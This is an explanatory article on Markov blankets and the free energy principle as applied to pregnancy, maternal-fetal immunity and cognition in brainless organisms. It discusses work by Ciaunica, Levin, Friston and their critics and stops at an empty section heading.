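# Anna Ciaunica, Michael Levin and Karl Friston on nested selves and Markov blankets

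## The two papers and the concept of a Markov blanket

In 2023 the philosopher and cognitive scientist Anna Ciaunica and her co-authors published two papers on how a human self begins and which parts of the body take part in cognition. *Nested Selves* (Ciaunica, Levin and colleagues, 2023) treats pregnancy as one self-organizing system growing inside another. A system is self-organizing when order emerges from the interactions of its parts with each other and with their surroundings. *The brain is not mental!* (Ciaunica, Shmeleva and Levin, 2023) argues that all the cells of the body, not only nerve cells, are cognitive in a minimal sense. Both papers draw on a body of theory about how living things keep themselves apart from their environment. The central concept of that theory is a statistical boundary called the Markov blanket.

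Anna Ciaunica is a principal investigator at the Centre for Philosophy of Science of the University of Lisbon and also works at University College London (UCL). According to her profile at the research network NetIAS, she aims to find out what self-consciousness is and how it develops in relation to the body and its surroundings. Michael Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University, where he directs the Allen Discovery Center. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at UCL, originated the free energy principle, the theory behind most of what follows. The Academy of Medical Sciences lists his specialities as theoretical neurobiology, neuroimaging and psychiatry.

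Ciaunica and Levin are authors of both papers, while Friston and Fernando Rosas are authors of *Nested Selves* only. According to the contributions note in *The brain is not mental!*, Ciaunica wrote the full draft, Evgeniya Shmeleva wrote the section on the immune system, and Levin and Shmeleva gave feedback. That paper's claim about cognition in all cells is therefore mainly Ciaunica's, and it would be a mistake to cite Friston for it.

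### What the blanket is

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for networks of variables in which arrows mark influence. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables that influence it), its children (the variables it influences) and its children's other parents. These other parents are included because they can carry information about the variable even when neither influences the other. For example, suppose that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Someone who hears the alarm and then learns of an earthquake has less reason to suspect a burglar.

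Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, give the formal condition. In words rather than symbols it reads:

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

The vertical bar means "given". Anyone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside, and vice versa. This is a much weaker condition than isolation, because the inside and outside may be strongly correlated as long as the blanket accounts for all the correlation.

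An invented cell with one receptor shows the arithmetic. An outside condition E is 1 when a toxin surrounds the cell and 0 when none does. E drives a sensor S, the receptor, which is on with probability 0.9 in the presence of the toxin and 0.1 in its absence. S in turn drives an internal state I, a chemical alarm, which is on with probability 0.8 when the receptor is on and 0.2 when it is off. Then:

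P(I=1 | E=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(I=1 | E=0) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

An observer who can see only the alarm can therefore learn a good deal from it about the toxin. But if the observer can also see that the receptor is on, the probability of the alarm is 0.8 whether or not toxin is present. The product rule holds too. If toxin is present a tenth of the time, then when the receptor is on, the chance of toxin is 0.5, the chance of the alarm is 0.8, and the chance of both is their product, 0.4.

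This example leaves out active states, because nothing the cell does affects the outside. If the cell had a tail that the alarm switched on to carry it out of the toxin, the receptor alone would no longer be enough for a blanket. An observer who knew the receptor's reading could still learn something from the alarm about where the cell would be a moment later, so the blanket would also have to include the state of the tail.

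In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston (2019) splits the blanket into sensory and active states. The outside affects the inside through sensory states, which internal states do not act on. The inside affects the outside through active states, which external states do not act on. Influence therefore runs in a loop from external to sensory to internal to active states, and back to external states. In the reading of Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020), in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, a real cell's membrane receptors would count as sensory states and the filaments of the cytoskeleton beneath the membrane as active states.

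The loop makes the definition more complicated than the one-way example suggests. Beck and Ramstead describe a system in which the inside and the outside each change only in response to themselves and the blanket, and the random noise on each part is independent. Inside and outside are then independent given the blanket's whole history, because the blanket acts as a known input to two separate systems. But as Beck and Ramstead point out, they are generally not independent given only the blanket's state at a single instant. A system whose inside and outside interact only through the blanket can therefore fail a test of independence at one instant. Whether blankets are real boundaries of organisms is disputed. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) ran this single-instant test on simulated chemical spots that grow and divide, and a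 thin blanket at the spot's edge failed it.

### Free energy and active inference

So far the blanket is only a pattern of dependence. The free energy principle adds a claim about behaviour: a system that keeps itself in existence can be described as minimizing a bound on how improbable its sensory states are. That bound is the variational free energy, an informational quantity that differs from the free energy of thermodynamics. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

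F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here s is the hidden state of the world (E in the example, not the sensor S), and o is the observation, the sensor's reading. The system's internal states encode q(s), a probability distribution over possible hidden states, which the literature calls a belief. The posterior p(s|o) is the distribution that Bayes' rule would yield from the same observation, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(s) is from it. The remaining term, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the observation, in a technical sense unrelated to feeling startled. It is large when the observation is improbable under the system's generative model, its probabilistic account of how its sensory states are caused.

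A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. F is therefore always at least as large as the surprise, so it is an upper bound. The bound is useful because, to compute surprise directly, a system would have to average over every hidden state that could have produced the observation, a calculation that *Perception and self-organized instability* describes as intractable. Free energy needs only q and the generative model, because the formula above is equal to the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(s,o).

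In the toxin example, suppose that the cell's generative model has the right probabilities for the receptor and gives toxin a prior probability of 0.1, and that the receptor turns on.

| Stage | Belief that toxin is present | KL term | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor on, belief unchanged | 0.10 | 0.37 | 1.71 | 2.08 |
| Belief revised | 0.50 | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Cell has swum clear, receptor off, belief revised again | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

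Perception is the step from the first row to the second. Revising the belief removes the KL term but cannot lower the surprise, because p(o) does not depend on q. To lower the surprise, the cell has to act to change what it senses. Active inference is the account of perception and action based on this distinction, in which a system revises its expectations or acts to make them true.

In the example, the low prior for toxin is both a forecast and the reason the cell leaves. Tschantz and colleagues state explicitly that in active inference an organism's goals enter its model as expectations of favourable observations, such as a blood temperature of 37 degrees. Because the results of an action lie in the future, the organism has to choose actions by their expected free energy, which favours those likely to bring about the preferred observations or reduce uncertainty. Without a bias towards favourable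 observations, even an organism whose model fitted the world perfectly would have no reason to prefer one state to another.

Taken alone, all this implies very little about mind. Palacios and colleagues call the talk of belief an "as if" interpretation, and compare it with saying that a folding molecule tries to minimize its thermodynamic energy. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) apply the scheme to two pendulum clocks hanging from one movable beam, which is the blanket between them. As the clocks fall into step, the state of one comes to carry information about the state of the other, so each clock formally "infers" its neighbour. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this mere active inference. They reserve the term adaptive active inference for systems whose generative model covers the future consequences of different actions, like an animal that keeps away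 from a riverbank because of what would happen if it fell in. The distinction is needed because a pair of clocks would count as agents if having a Markov blanket were enough.

### Blankets within blankets

A body contains organs, and organs contain cells. If each of these is a distinguishable thing, then on this theory each has a Markov blanket, and Kirchhoff and colleagues describe organisms as Markov blankets of Markov blankets. A cell and its blanket can be treated as one unit, and many such units can form a group. Some units may carry influences in from the surroundings and others may carry influences out, while the rest interact with the surroundings only through them. The group then has sensory, active and internal parts of its own, and its blanket consists of cells that each have a blanket. Organs form organisms in the same way.

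Kirchhoff and colleagues add the condition that the behaviour of the whole has to feed back on the parts and constrain them, usually on a slower timescale than the parts' own. They intend this to distinguish an organism from a heap of cells. Palacios and colleagues similarly distinguish a multicellular animal from a culture of cells in a dish.

The outermost blanket need not coincide with the skin. The water boatman, an insect, traps air bubbles among the hairs of its abdomen and breathes from them under water. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of its blanket because the insect could not minimize free energy without them. This test is looser than the formal definition, since an animal depends on many things that do not screen its inside from its outside. In *Nested Selves* the inner system is another developing human being, and Ciaunica and colleagues propose that mother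 and fetus share a blanket, one set of boundary states that both separates and connects them.

Kirchhoff and colleagues say explicitly that they had not shown that nested blankets emerge by self-organization, and they point to simulations by Palacios and colleagues for that demonstration. Friston, Kirchhoff, Parr and Palacios co-wrote both papers, so the simulations come from the same research programme and are not an independent check on it.

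The first simulation has sixteen identical cells. Each can become one of three types, internal, active or sensory, and each type secretes its own signal, which fades with distance. A cell's type is uncertain at first. Its generative model specifies which signals a cell of each type should sense. An internal cell should sense signals from internal and active cells, a sensory cell from sensory and active cells, and an active cell from all three types. The cell computes its prediction error, the difference between the signals it predicts and those it receives. It weights this error by precision, the confidence given to a signal, measured as inverse variance. To reduce the error, the cell updates the probabilities for its type, changes what it secretes, and moves.

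The sixteen cells settled into layers, with one internal cell in the middle, active cells around it and sensory cells on the rim. Palacios and colleagues rightly call this layout emergent, because they had not specified the cells' positions or the number of each type. But they did program the blanket condition into every cell: internal and sensory cells expect no signals from each other. The simulation shows that cells with these expectations and short-range signals can find a spatial arrangement that fulfils them.

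For the second simulation, Palacios and colleagues took sixteen groups of sixteen cells and gave every cell the same expectations about its role in its group and its group's role in the whole. The groups arranged themselves into the same three layers, and free energy fell as they did so. To save computation, Palacios and colleagues simulated only one group cell by cell and assumed that the other fifteen behaved on average like it. The cells in that group settled their local types almost at once but took much longer to agree that their group was an active one, and some stayed uncertain until the last time step.

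Random variation in the starting positions did not change the sixteen-cell layout, but small changes in how fast the signals fade or how readily the cells move did. Cells that start too far from the final arrangement may never form a bounded structure, and the runs show only the last stage of the process. The simulation also has no environment beyond the cells themselves, so the sensory cells on the rim of the finished cluster have nothing outside it to sense. Palacios and colleagues present the work as a proof of principle, in which the cells are more an analogy than a model of real cell signalling. They took no measurements from organisms, and they assume that natural selection would have supplied the expectations they programmed in.

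## Pregnancy as one self developing within another

Unlike the simulated cells of Palacios and colleagues, which start out separate and gather into a whole, a human being starts inside a whole that already exists. In *Nested Selves*, Ciaunica and colleagues argue that this matters for understanding what a self is. The argument in the paper's abstract has four steps. First, not everyone can be pregnant, but everyone has grown within another person's body, so pregnancy concerns all human beings. Second, the immune system takes part in biological self-organization alongside the nervous system, which provides a sense of self. Third, in pregnancy two immune systems must negotiate an exchange of resources and information for both bodies to keep regulating themselves. Fourth, Ciaunica and colleagues use active inference to propose a mechanism for this relationship, in which mother and fetus share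 Markov blankets.

The first step is clearly true but proves little by itself. Everyone was also once a single cell, but that doesn't mean a theory of the self must be about fertilized eggs. Growing inside another body matters to the theory only if it shapes the resulting self, which the other steps have to establish. The immune system is a sensible place to look for such an effect, because much of its work is telling the body's own cells from foreign ones, and pregnancy makes that unusually hard.

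### How many individuals one embryo yields

The abstract of *Nested Selves* also points to an earlier stage of life, when interactions between cells determine how many individuals a single blastoderm contains. The blastoderm is the sheet of cells from which an embryo forms, and in birds it is a flat disc on top of the yolk. Levin's other writings explain the example with an experiment on duck eggs, in which scratching the disc with a fine needle cuts it into islands that cannot signal to one another until the scratches heal. In an intact disc, the first region to begin organizing an embryo suppresses the same process elsewhere, so one embryo forms. In a scratched disc, that suppression cannot reach the other islands, so several may each organize an embryo, producing twins or triplets that are sometimes joined. The French embryologist Hubert Lutz produced twins from duck blastoderms this way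 in the 1940s.

Scratching the disc changes the number of individuals by changing which cells can communicate at the decisive time, while their genes stay the same. This is good evidence that development produces the boundary of an individual. It is weaker as a model of pregnancy, because in the duck egg one tissue with one genome becomes one animal or several, whereas mother and fetus have different genomes from the start. The puzzle in pregnancy is how they remain two while so closely joined.

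### Co-embodiment and co-homeostasis

Two years earlier, in *The First Prior*, Ciaunica, Constant and colleagues (2021) had already made the case for starting in the womb. They begin from predictive processing, a family of theories in which what a person perceives depends on expectations from earlier experience. If so, those expectations must have started somewhere, and they look for that beginning before birth. They describe development in the womb as co-embodiment, in which one body develops within another, and co-homeostasis, in which mother and fetus jointly regulate vital bodily conditions. The preprint's abstract contrasts this two-way regulation with the common picture of a fetus passively contained in the womb.

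Physiology supports the second term fairly well. According to *The Placenta and the Integration of Mother and Fetus*, a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press, the fetus relies on the mother for oxygen, digestion, temperature control and waste removal. But fetal tissue also regulates the mother. The trophoblast, the outer layer of the embryo, secretes the hormone hCG, which stimulates the mother's ovary to make progesterone. Progesterone limits the immune response against the embryo and makes the uterine tissue pliable. Later in pregnancy, another placental hormone makes the mother's body less sensitive to insulin, which leaves more glucose in the blood for the fetus. The mother's heart also pumps about 40% more blood.

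None of this requires the fetus to have a self in any psychological sense, since a transplanted kidney also regulates its host. Ciaunica uses movement to argue that the fetus does have such a self.

### The evidence from fetal movement

Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica (2024), in *Sensorimotor foundations of self-consciousness in utero*, review ultrasound and brain-recording studies and argue that fetuses anticipate the results of what they do. The main observations run as follows:

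| Gestational age | Observation |
|---|---|
| 7 weeks 2 days | First small sideways bends of the head or rump |
| 8 weeks | Movements of the trunk, head and limbs together |
| 10–15 weeks | Thumb sucking |
| 14–22 weeks | The hand moves more slowly when it touches the eye than when it touches the mouth |
| From 19 weeks | The mouth opens before the hand reaches it |
| 33 weeks | Brain responses to an unexpected change in a series of tones |

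The argument is that if the hand slows before it touches the eye, the touch cannot have caused the slowing, so something in the fetus must have prepared the movement for its target. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica also describe fetuses repeatedly touching the boundary between skin with nerve endings and skin without, and following that boundary across the forehead as the nerves spread. They take such behaviour as a sign of prereflective self-consciousness, an awareness of oneself as acting that does not require thinking about oneself.

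Part of their evidence comes from twins. Castiello, Becchio and colleagues (2010), in *Wired to Be Social*, filmed five pairs of twin fetuses for 20 minutes at 14 weeks and again at 18 weeks. Two judges who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the arm movements by target. Across the ten fetuses, 31 of 330 movements ended on the other twin at 14 weeks, and 96 of 328 at 18 weeks. Reaches towards the twin also lasted longer and spent longer slowing down than reaches towards the wall of the uterus. In this they resembled the fetuses' reaches towards their own eyes. These differences are better evidence than the rise in contact, which might only mean that growing twins run out of room.

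Ten fetuses is a small sample, and only 58% of the recorded movements were clear enough to measure. The scanner took four images a second, so a one-second reach gives about four points for estimating when the hand began to slow. An analyst manually marked the wrist in each image. A twin also differs physically from the uterine wall and may move or give way. Still, the study gives some reason to think that fetal reaching is more than a fixed reflex by mid-pregnancy.

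This kind of control is far from self-consciousness, since a thermostat with a good controller also slows its heating before the room reaches the target temperature. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica acknowledge that further work is needed to link these early perceptions to subjective experience. Yet elsewhere in the same review they describe the 18-week fetus as "acting with knowledge", which is a stronger claim than the observed movements support.

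Twins also show little about the relation of fetus to mother, but two other findings are more relevant. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica cite a study in which fetuses moved less when their mother touched her abdomen but not when another adult did. D'Adamo, Dall'Asta and colleagues, in *Prenatal behavioral contagion through maternal yawning and fetal resonance*, found that fetuses yawn more when their mothers yawn. The timing matched better in real mother–fetus pairs than in pairs the researchers had recombined, so coincidence is a less likely explanation.

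### Where the blanket would be

The title *Nested Selves* and its subtitle on "shared Markov blankets" suggest two arrangements that are easily confused. If the blankets are nested, like those of cells in an organ, the fetus has its own blanket within the mother's, and influences from the outside world must cross the mother's boundary before reaching the fetus. Two systems share a blanket when the active states of one are the sensory states of the other. For example, the embryo releases the hormone hCG, and the mother's ovary responds to its concentration.

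One pregnancy can have both arrangements, but "the mother" means something different in each. In the nested arrangement, she is the whole pregnant organism, and the fetus is part of her interior. In the shared arrangement, she is the pregnant organism minus the fetus, which is on the other side of a boundary from her. Modelers have to specify which meaning they are using before they can write down the model's internal and external states.

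The placenta is the obvious candidate for a shared blanket. Santaguida, Pagnoni and Bergamasco (2026), in *The fetus/infant*, follow *Nested Selves* and give the placenta "properties analogous to a Markov blanket", because it both separates the two organisms and carries chemical signals between them. The placenta is only analogous to a blanket because much also passes between mother and fetus by routes that bypass it. Santaguida and colleagues include the mother's voice, heartbeat and body warmth in what the fetus senses. They also report an experiment in which fetuses repeatedly heard a melody during the last weeks of pregnancy, and their hearts responded to it a month after birth. The melody reached them through tissue and fluid, not through placental exchange. Kicks travel the other way, through the wall of the uterus. The blanket would therefore also have to include at least the uterine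 wall, the membranes and the amniotic fluid.

Cells that migrate between mother and fetus are harder to model than hormones. According to Diagnostics World News (2026), the German pathologist Georg Schmorl documented fetal cells in mothers' blood in 1893, and researchers now know that cells pass in both directions and can remain in their new host. Unlike a hormone, which carries an influence across a boundary, a migrating cell is itself part of one body's interior and becomes part of the other's. A model that permanently classifies its variables as internal, boundary or external states cannot represent this change.

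There is also no clean anatomical boundary between mother and fetus. According to the Oxford University Press textbook supplement, fetal cells settle in the mother's arteries, her blood flows through spaces that fetal tissue has built, and in places connective tissue from the two forms one continuous tissue. This doesn't by itself rule out a Markov blanket between them. Bhat, Parr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Immunoceptive inference* that a Markov blanket is a separation of information and need not match any physical boundary.

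The idea that the placenta is a Markov blanket between mother and fetus has to be tested with data. *Maternal-fetal dialogue and immunological programming*, a 2026 review, describes a correlation between mother and fetus in blood levels of IL-10, a signalling protein that dampens inflammation. That correlation alone doesn't show whether the placenta is the blanket for this signal. If it is, the correlation should disappear once the relevant states of the placenta are known. If the correlation persists, something else links the two levels, perhaps shared genes or an infection that reached both mother and fetus.

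Santaguida and colleagues propose that the infant's boundary moves at birth to the skin and the mother's breast, with crying, vocalizing and movement as the active states. This works for feeding and touch, but a complete Markov blanket would also include the eyes and ears, and it could not depend on the breast, since bottle-fed babies have a boundary too.

Their larger aim is to explain attachment, the bond between child and caregiver. The psychiatrist John Bowlby held that children form internal working models, which include expectations about whether a caregiver will come when needed. Santaguida and colleagues treat these as generative models and suggest that they have roots before birth in what the fetus learns about the mother's body. They rightly call this possibility "speculative rather than empirically established", since remembering a melody is evidence of learning but does not amount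 to expecting that someone will come.

### Why the mother's immune system tolerates the fetus

Half of the fetal genome comes from the father and encodes proteins that the mother's immune system could treat as foreign. In most pregnancies her immune system does not attack the fetus, yet it still fights infections. Inflammation helps the embryo implant and returns to help start labour. In between, regulatory T cells, a class of white blood cell that suppresses other immune cells, help restrain the immune response. *Insights into the maternal-fetal interface from spatial multi-omics*, another 2026 review, concludes that immune regulation at this interface depends more on how cells are arranged than on how many there are of each kind.

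Fred Hutch's March 2026 research report *Recruit, retain, restrain* describes one study of how this works. Maurice, McCartney and colleagues took placentas and blood from healthy pregnancies that ended in routine caesareans. On the maternal side of the placenta they found many CD8+ memory T cells, which can kill infected cells and respond quickly to threats the body has met before. When the fetus was male, they could use the difference in sex to confirm that these cells were the mother's. The cells were highly activated, but none of the activated cells bound the Y-chromosome proteins the team tested, so there was no sign that they were reacting to a male fetus in that way.

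The team proposes that general inflammatory signals draw the cells to the placenta and keep them there, while other substances suppress their activity. In culture, three such signals made T cells secrete interferon gamma, which promotes inflammation. Adding TGF-β1, a signalling protein, or kynurenine, a product of the amino acid tryptophan, drastically reduced that secretion. However, Y-chromosome proteins are only a few of those a fetus can inherit from its father, and all the samples came from the end of pregnancy. In *Defining nature, responses and drivers of regulatory- and conventional CD4+ T cells*, Verleng, Busselaar and colleagues (2026) found signs that a different class of maternal T cells, CD4+ cells, does recognize specific targets in the lining of the uterus, also at term.

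Bhat and colleagues offer an active-inference account of tolerance as part of a wider theory of brain and immunity. They compare tolerance with sensory attenuation. In active inference, a person about to lift an arm predicts that the arm is moving, while sensory signals indicate that it is still. To act, the nervous system has to briefly lower the precision of those signals so that the prediction can override them and cause the movement. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the mother's immune system similarly gives less weight to signals that would otherwise count as evidence of a threat.

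The signal is MHC-I, a molecule on the surface of almost all body cells that displays fragments of proteins from inside the cell. If a cell displays a fragment of a virus, a matching CD8+ T cell can kill it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior probability of infection is 0.1, and that a suspicious MHC-I signal appears with probability 0.9 in infection and 0.1 without it. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of infection to 0.5. If the immune system treats the signal as much less reliable, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the same signal raises it only to about 0.14, and the response should be correspondingly small. On this hypothesis, attenuating the signal too little could lead to miscarriage or to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure.

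Bhat and colleagues did not simulate any of this. They say new simulations don't belong in a conceptual paper, and they leave the pregnancy case for later work. Their hypothesis also blurs the difference between sending fewer signals and giving each signal less weight, which a simulation would have to distinguish. As support, they cite the finding that fetal tissue displays unusually little MHC-I, but this means fewer signals, which could explain tolerance without any reduction in the weight given to each. The T-cell study fits the general idea that something reduces the response. It does not support the specific claim about weight, because the restraint it found acts on cells activated by general inflammatory signals and does not require an MHC-I signal from the fetus.

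The analogy with sensory attenuation also has a conceptual problem. Sensory attenuation applies to the consequences of a system's own actions, so Bhat and colleagues describe the growth of the fetus as "self-generated proliferation". That description makes sense if the fetus is part of the mother, but if it is another agent on the other side of a shared boundary, its growth is not a consequence of her own actions, and the analogy is much weaker.

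### Can a statistical boundary be a real one?

So far the question has been whether the placenta satisfies the definition of a blanket. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more basic objection by separating two uses of the term. A "Pearl blanket" is part of a model, and the modeller uses it to identify which variables can be ignored when inferring others. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a boundary in the world, between an agent and its environment. The mathematics was developed for Pearl blankets. Treating a blanket as a boundary in the world requires further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics cannot establish.

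This objection is serious for pregnancy. A modeller can choose variables that place the fetus inside the mother's blanket or variables that place it outside. Both models may be useful, but neither would settle whether there is one self or two unless we had an independent reason to prefer its variables.

In *Laying Down a Forking Path*, also from 2022, Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer object from the standpoint of enactivism, which understands mind through the activity by which living things produce and maintain themselves. They argue that an organism distinguishes itself from its surroundings through processes that sustain one another, and that a Markov blanket is not the same thing as this activity. They also object that the free energy principle assumes a steady state, in which the system's long-run statistics stay fixed. Living things have histories that can change the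 variables and laws that describe them. A fetus is an especially good example, since it grows from a ball of cells into a baby while the placenta grows alongside it and is then discarded.

Proponents of active inference have answered both objections, with uneven success. In a commentary called *The Empire Strikes Back*, Maxwell Ramstead questioned the distinction between the two kinds of blanket and appealed to instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools and need not mirror the structure of what they describe. This position is respectable, but a model can be useful for describing mother and fetus without showing where one self ends and the other begins, which is what *Nested Selves* would most need. The reply about steady states is stronger. Friston and colleagues have since restated the principle in terms of the paths that a system takes through time, which loosens the requirement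 of a fixed steady state. Beck and Ramstead's detection algorithm lets a component's label change from external to boundary or internal, and they tested it on a burning fuse and a simulated cell, among other things. In principle, such a method could follow a cell that moves from fetus to mother, but it would still need measurements of a pregnancy.

### Part of the mother, or partner in a relation

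Other philosophers describe the relation between fetus and mother without using Markov blankets. The traditional account treats the mother as a container. Barry Smith and Berit Brogaard compared the fetus to a tub of yogurt in a refrigerator because it has a complete outer surface of its own. Elselijn Kingma argues instead that the fetus is part of the pregnant organism. The textbook supplement gives three reasons for this view: the umbilical cord joins the two, no line through the placenta separates fetal from maternal tissue, and the mother's body regulates the fetus much as it regulates a kidney.

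Kingma answers the objection that mother and fetus compete for calcium and iron by pointing out that muscles and gut also compete for oxygen, and this seems sufficient. The supplement's reply to the objection that the fetus has a different genome is less convincing. The reply is that the body also contains vast numbers of microbes with their own genomes, but many people would deny that gut bacteria are parts of a person.

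Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher (2020), in *Pregnant Agencies*, accept much of Kingma's criticism of the container view but find Kingma's own account too static. A newly implanted embryo and a fetus near term interact with the mother in very different ways, and calling both parts of her leaves out this difference. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher propose that mother and fetus participate in a relation that itself develops and on which both depend.

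Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher's best example is implantation. The embryo secretes hCG, which removes substances that keep it from sticking to the uterine lining, and then rolls along the surface until it finds a receptive place. Meanwhile, cells in the lining change into specialized types that can support it. Both processes have to happen within a short window, and the two cite clinical studies in which about 75% of pregnancy losses occur at this stage. They call the embryo an agent because it produces its own boundary, regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, and does so by the norms of its own metabolism. A bacterium is also an agent by that standard, so "participation" here doesn't imply experience.

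Kingma's account fits well with nested blankets, since a part can have its own boundary inside the whole, as a cell does. The relational account is closer to a shared blanket, though Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher work in the enactive tradition and do not need the statistics. All of them could agree on every fact about hormones and tissue and still disagree about how many organisms are present. A more useful difference is how the accounts treat change over time. On a strict part–whole view, something has to end the fetus's status as a part, and the philosopher D. H. Mellor chose the cutting of the umbilical cord. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher can let the relation change gradually from implantation onwards, which fits the biology better but gives a much less definite answer to when there are two organisms.

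## The argument that cognition is not confined to neurons

A newly implanted embryo has no nerve cells, yet Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher count it as an agent. *The brain is not mental!* goes further and attributes cognition to every living cell, including the skin and kidney cells of an adult. Ciaunica and her co-authors do not number the steps of their argument, but it amounts to this:

1. Cognition is "information processing within a self-organizing system".
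2. Every living cell is a self-organizing system.
3. Every living cell processes information.
4. Every living cell is therefore cognitive.
5. Many of the body's cells are outside the brain, so the brain has no monopoly on cognition.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Few biologists would deny that cells organize themselves, or that they process information in the loose sense of responding to signals in ways that depend on their own state. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on how cognition is defined. Ciaunica and her co-authors are fairly open about this. They write that if cognition means information processing, all bodily cells are cognitive "in this minimal sense", and in a footnote they thank a reviewer for pressing them to clarify the point. But they also draw the far bolder conclusion that "we literally think with all the cells of our bodies".

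### Two definitions of cognition

The paper also quotes a stricter definition by Pamela Lyon, a leading theorist of basal cognition, the study of sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in organisms and cells without a nervous system. Lyon defines cognition as the mechanisms by which an organism becomes familiar with, values and acts on its surroundings to meet its needs, above all survival, growth and reproduction. The minimal definition does not include valuing. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison is doing more than processing information, because sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it.

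An artificial material shows how much the two definitions differ. In *What Counts As A Mind?*, Lawrence describes a gel containing gold particles that researchers in Finland made. At first, the gel melts in heat but not in light. After exposure to both together, it melts in light alone, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that had accompanied food.

| Case | Minimal definition | Lyon's definition |
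|---|---|---|
| Free-living bacterium | Cognitive | Cognitive |
| Kidney cell in a body | Cognitive | Doubtful, because most of the needs it serves are the body's |
| Pocket calculator | Not cognitive, because it does not organize itself | Not cognitive |
| Gel that "learns" to melt in light | Depends on what counts as self-organization | Not cognitive, because it has no needs |

The kidney cell matters most for the paper's argument. A bacterium has to find its own food and keep itself alive, whereas a kidney cell lives in conditions that the rest of the body regulates. If the kidney cell is badly damaged, it may kill itself, which benefits the body. So even strong evidence of cognition in bacteria would not by itself show cognition in human cells.

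Lyon's definition belongs to what she calls the biogenic approach, which starts from the facts of biology and works up to the human case. The anthropogenic approach takes human cognition as the model and works down. Researchers who start from humans may never think to test whether a brainless organism can learn, while those who start from bacteria risk applying human terms too quickly when they find a resemblance. The biogenic approach gives good reason to do the experiments, but it doesn't tell us how to interpret the results.

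### The evidence from organisms without brains

Much of the evidence comes from biofilms, colonies of bacteria attached to a surface. In 2015 Jintao Liu and colleagues found that the outer cells of a *Bacillus subtilis* biofilm periodically pause their growth, which lets nutrients through to the starved cells inside. The same year Arthur Prindle and colleagues found an electrical signal that coordinates the two regions. Starved cells release potassium ions, which change the voltage across their neighbours' membranes, and the neighbours release potassium in turn. *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* quotes the Prindle team's name for this relay, a "bucket brigade". Bacteria that lacked the gene for one potassium channel relayed the signal poorly. *The brain is not mental!* mistakenly credits Prindle's discovery of the electrical signalling to Liu's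 study.

Potassium waves from *B. subtilis* can also travel beyond the colony and reach individual cells of another species, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, according to *Physical communication pathways in bacteria*. *Emergence of ion-channel-mediated electrical oscillations in Escherichia coli biofilms* reports that *E. coli* also shows synchronized voltage changes under stress from light. The first change depends on channels that respond to mechanical force, and the second on a potassium channel. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, devised for nerve impulses in squid, help to explain both changes.

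All this is good evidence of communication, but not of memory. The best experiment on memory in bacteria is by Chih-Yu Yang and colleagues in 2020. They shone light on parts of a biofilm, and for hours afterwards the exposed cells responded to swings in potassium in the opposite way from their neighbours, so the pattern of light stayed visible. A past event had changed the cells' later responses, but a suntan also changes how skin responds to later sunlight, and the experiment did not test whether the imprint was useful to the bacteria.

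Slime moulds provide stronger evidence. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that crawls in search of food. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge coated with quinine or caffeine, which they normally avoid but which were harmless at that dose. The slime moulds hesitated at first, but after several days they crossed about as readily as those on a plain bridge. After two days without the substance they hesitated again. Those used to quinine still avoided caffeine, so tiredness or a general loss of sensitivity is unlikely to explain the change. This fading response is habituation, the simplest form of learning. Vogel and Dussutour then fused trained slime moulds with untrained ones, and the merged cells behaved as if trained.

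A 2019 study by Aurèle Boussard and colleagues suggests that the trained cell passed on sodium it had absorbed. The team spent six days training slime moulds to tolerate salt, dried them into a dormant state for a month and then revived them. The slime moulds still tolerated salt and still contained the sodium they had absorbed during training. Untrained slime moulds that the team forced to absorb sodium for two hours behaved as if they had been trained.

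A sceptic can say that the slime mould gets used to salt by filling up with it, which is closer to acclimatization than to learning. Michael Levin gives a general answer to such objections in the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, where he complains that people withdraw the word "memory" as soon as somebody finds the mechanism, and asks what besides physics they expected to find underneath. That is fair, since nobody stopped believing in human memory when neuroscientists found changes at synapses. But the objection about salt is more specific. A synapse can store the link between a bell and food without containing either, whereas the slime mould seems to store the salt itself. It is hard to see how that mechanism could link one event with another.

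The evidence that brainless organisms can learn to link events, which is called associative learning, is much weaker. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea plants had learned to associate moving air with light. Lawrence, who is sympathetic to the idea of plant intelligence and works for a laboratory that studies it, writes that nobody has been able to replicate the result.

### Memory after the loss of a brain

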